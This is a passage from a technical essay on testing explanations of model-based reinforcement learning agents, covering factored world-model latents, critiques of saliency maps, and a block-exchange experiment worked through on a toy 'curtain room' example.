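The KL term discourages both routes, but only for information that the transition model can't predict, and only when the KL exceeds the 3-nat threshold. In the curtain room, the KL stays below that threshold.

During imagined rollouts, only the transition model updates $x$, so $y$ has no further influence after the starting state. When the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder updates $x$ at every step, so $y$ can influence it again. A policy could therefore appear independent of the plane in imagination but still react to it in the real environment.

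Liu and colleagues' encoder computes the reward-relevant blocks from the current image and the previous reward-relevant blocks, plus the last action for the one-step controllable block. It doesn't use the previous reward-irrelevant blocks for this, so information stored in them can't carry over into the reward-relevant blocks. Distractor information could still leak in from the current image. TIA's task model also has its own encoder, so the distractor model's memory can't reach the policy.

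A researcher could measure the leakage through memory in a Denoised MDP by running the encoder twice with the same image, action and $x_{t-1}$, but taking $y_{t-1}$ and $z_{t-1}$ from another recording the second time. Any consistent difference in $x_t$ must come from the swapped blocks, and passing both versions of $x_t$ to the policy would show whether the difference affects the action.

CausalDreamer has no such guarantee, because its planner uses a reward head that can use information from all four blocks. Its partition therefore has to be tested just like one fitted to someone else's agent.

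### When the partition is only a hypothesis

A researcher might record an agent that learned directly from images, fit IFactor to the recordings and use the four blocks to explain the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent is in version B and closes the curtain whenever a plane is in view. IFactor could put the plane in the uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant block, which would be correct about the room but wouldn't show that the agent responds to the plane.

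Research on saliency maps shows that such an explanation can easily go untested. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Policy-Shaped Prediction uses a similar measure during training, but researchers more often use the maps to explain an agent that is already trained. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents.

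All 46 claims relied on reading the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One was supported by more saliency maps from additional runs, and the other two by experiments that changed the content of the picture to see how the agent responded.

Atrey and colleagues show the risk with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball into it. In one frame, the saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to support this account. If the tunnel caused the highlighting, the highlighting should have looked similar after the researchers mirrored the bricks. It didn't, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. At the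 least, the original map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

They recommend stating explanations that an experiment could refute, each with a concept, a representation the agent has learned and a resulting behaviour. For an agent in version B, one such explanation would be that it detects whether it is sunny and therefore opens the curtain only in sunshine. A researcher could test this by changing the weather in the simulator and seeing whether the agent acts differently. The claim that the weather is in the reward-relevant block does not predict a change in behaviour, because the policy might not use that information.

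Liu and colleagues' retraining test of IFactor shows what a new policy can learn to use, but the original policy may have relied on something else. Jha and colleagues' background test of CausalDreamer covers only the encoder, since they didn't measure how the planner's actions changed in response.

Wang and colleagues decoded videos from one block while holding the other constant, which is close to a suitable test. Giving a similarly altered latent state to a policy that reads every block, instead of to a decoder, would show which blocks affect the policy's actions.

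### Exchanging one block between trajectories

A more systematic version would exchange blocks between two recordings of the same agent:

1. Freeze the agent and record many trajectories.
2. Pick a latent state $z_i$ from one trajectory and $z_j$ from another.
3. Replace block $k$ of $z_i$ with the same block of $z_j$, and leave the other blocks as they are.
4. Compute the policy's action probabilities before and after the exchange.
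5. Repeat this for many pairs, for every block and for the whole latent state.

With $z_i^{k\leftarrow j}$ for the altered latent state, the effect of block $k$ is

$$E_k=\mathbb E_{i,j}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid z_i)-\pi(a\mid z_i^{k\leftarrow j})\big|\Big]$$

If the policy is deterministic, this measure is the share of exchanges that change the action. For continuous actions such as joint torques, the distance between the average actions could replace it. Exchanging the whole latent state gives a reference point for the other results, because it shows how often the action differs between two unrelated moments.

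Three agents in version B have latent states with one block per variable and policies that read all four blocks. The first follows the optimal policy and takes the weather from the weather block. The second closes the curtain when a plane is in view and otherwise acts optimally. The third also follows the optimal policy, but its encoder has leaked a copy of the weather into the curtain block, and its policy takes the weather only from that copy. We assume that the plane is in view half the time, independently of the weather.

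| Block exchanged | Optimal | Plane habit | Optimal, using the leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Weather | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Bird | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plane | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| All four | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Reward per step | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The optimal agent changes its action in half of the weather exchanges, because the other recording has different weather half the time. The second agent opens the curtain only if it is sunny and no plane is in view. Exchanging the weather block therefore changes its action only when no plane is in view, and exchanging the plane block does so only when it is sunny. A researcher might suspect this agent because of a low return, but would need the exchange to find out that the plane is responsible.

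The first and third agents behave identically in the room and earn the same reward. A researcher who relied only on the labels would wrongly conclude from the exchange that the third agent responds to the curtain. Changing the weather in the simulator and rendering a new image would correct the error, because both agents would then change their action every time. The simulator test shows which variable the agent responds to, while the exchange shows which block carries that variable to the policy.

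Atrey and colleagues use the term fat-hand intervention for a change that unintentionally alters other relevant things. Exchanging the third agent's curtain block is an example, since it also changes the weather. They also warn that changing pixels directly can produce images the game would never generate, and the network's output for those images may not be meaningful.

Block exchange has a similar problem. In the curtain room, the bird is always present when the curtain is closed. Under the optimal policy, the curtain is closed half the time and the bird is absent 40% of the time, so one bird exchange in five would combine a closed curtain with an absent bird. A neural network would not have been trained on this combination, so its output could be anything, even if the bird never affects its output in real situations. Exchanging the bird only between moments with the same curtain position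 would avoid this.

An effect of zero can also be misleading. Suppose three blocks each encode the weather and the policy acts on the value that most of them hold. Exchanging any one block would never change the action, because the other two would still form the majority. CausalDreamer's loss allows such duplication, so a careful test would exchange groups of blocks as well as single ones.

Experiments on agents with memory or a planner need further precautions. An encoder that updates the latent state from each new image may undo an exchange at the next step, so measuring a delayed effect requires repeating the exchange over several steps. CausalDreamer's planner uses up to 25 encoded frames, and a researcher would have to exchange the block in all of them. The planner also samples candidate actions at random, so both runs should use the same random numbers. Otherwise, the plans could differ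 for reasons unrelated to the exchange.

In version A, the optimal agent would take the same action after any of these exchanges, even if the entire latent state were replaced. Yet the agent learned to open the curtain because its world model predicted more reward with the curtain open. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to remove the curtain's effect on predicted reward and train a new policy in the altered model. If the agent plans before acting, the researcher could make the same change and see at once whether the agent still chooses to open the curtain.
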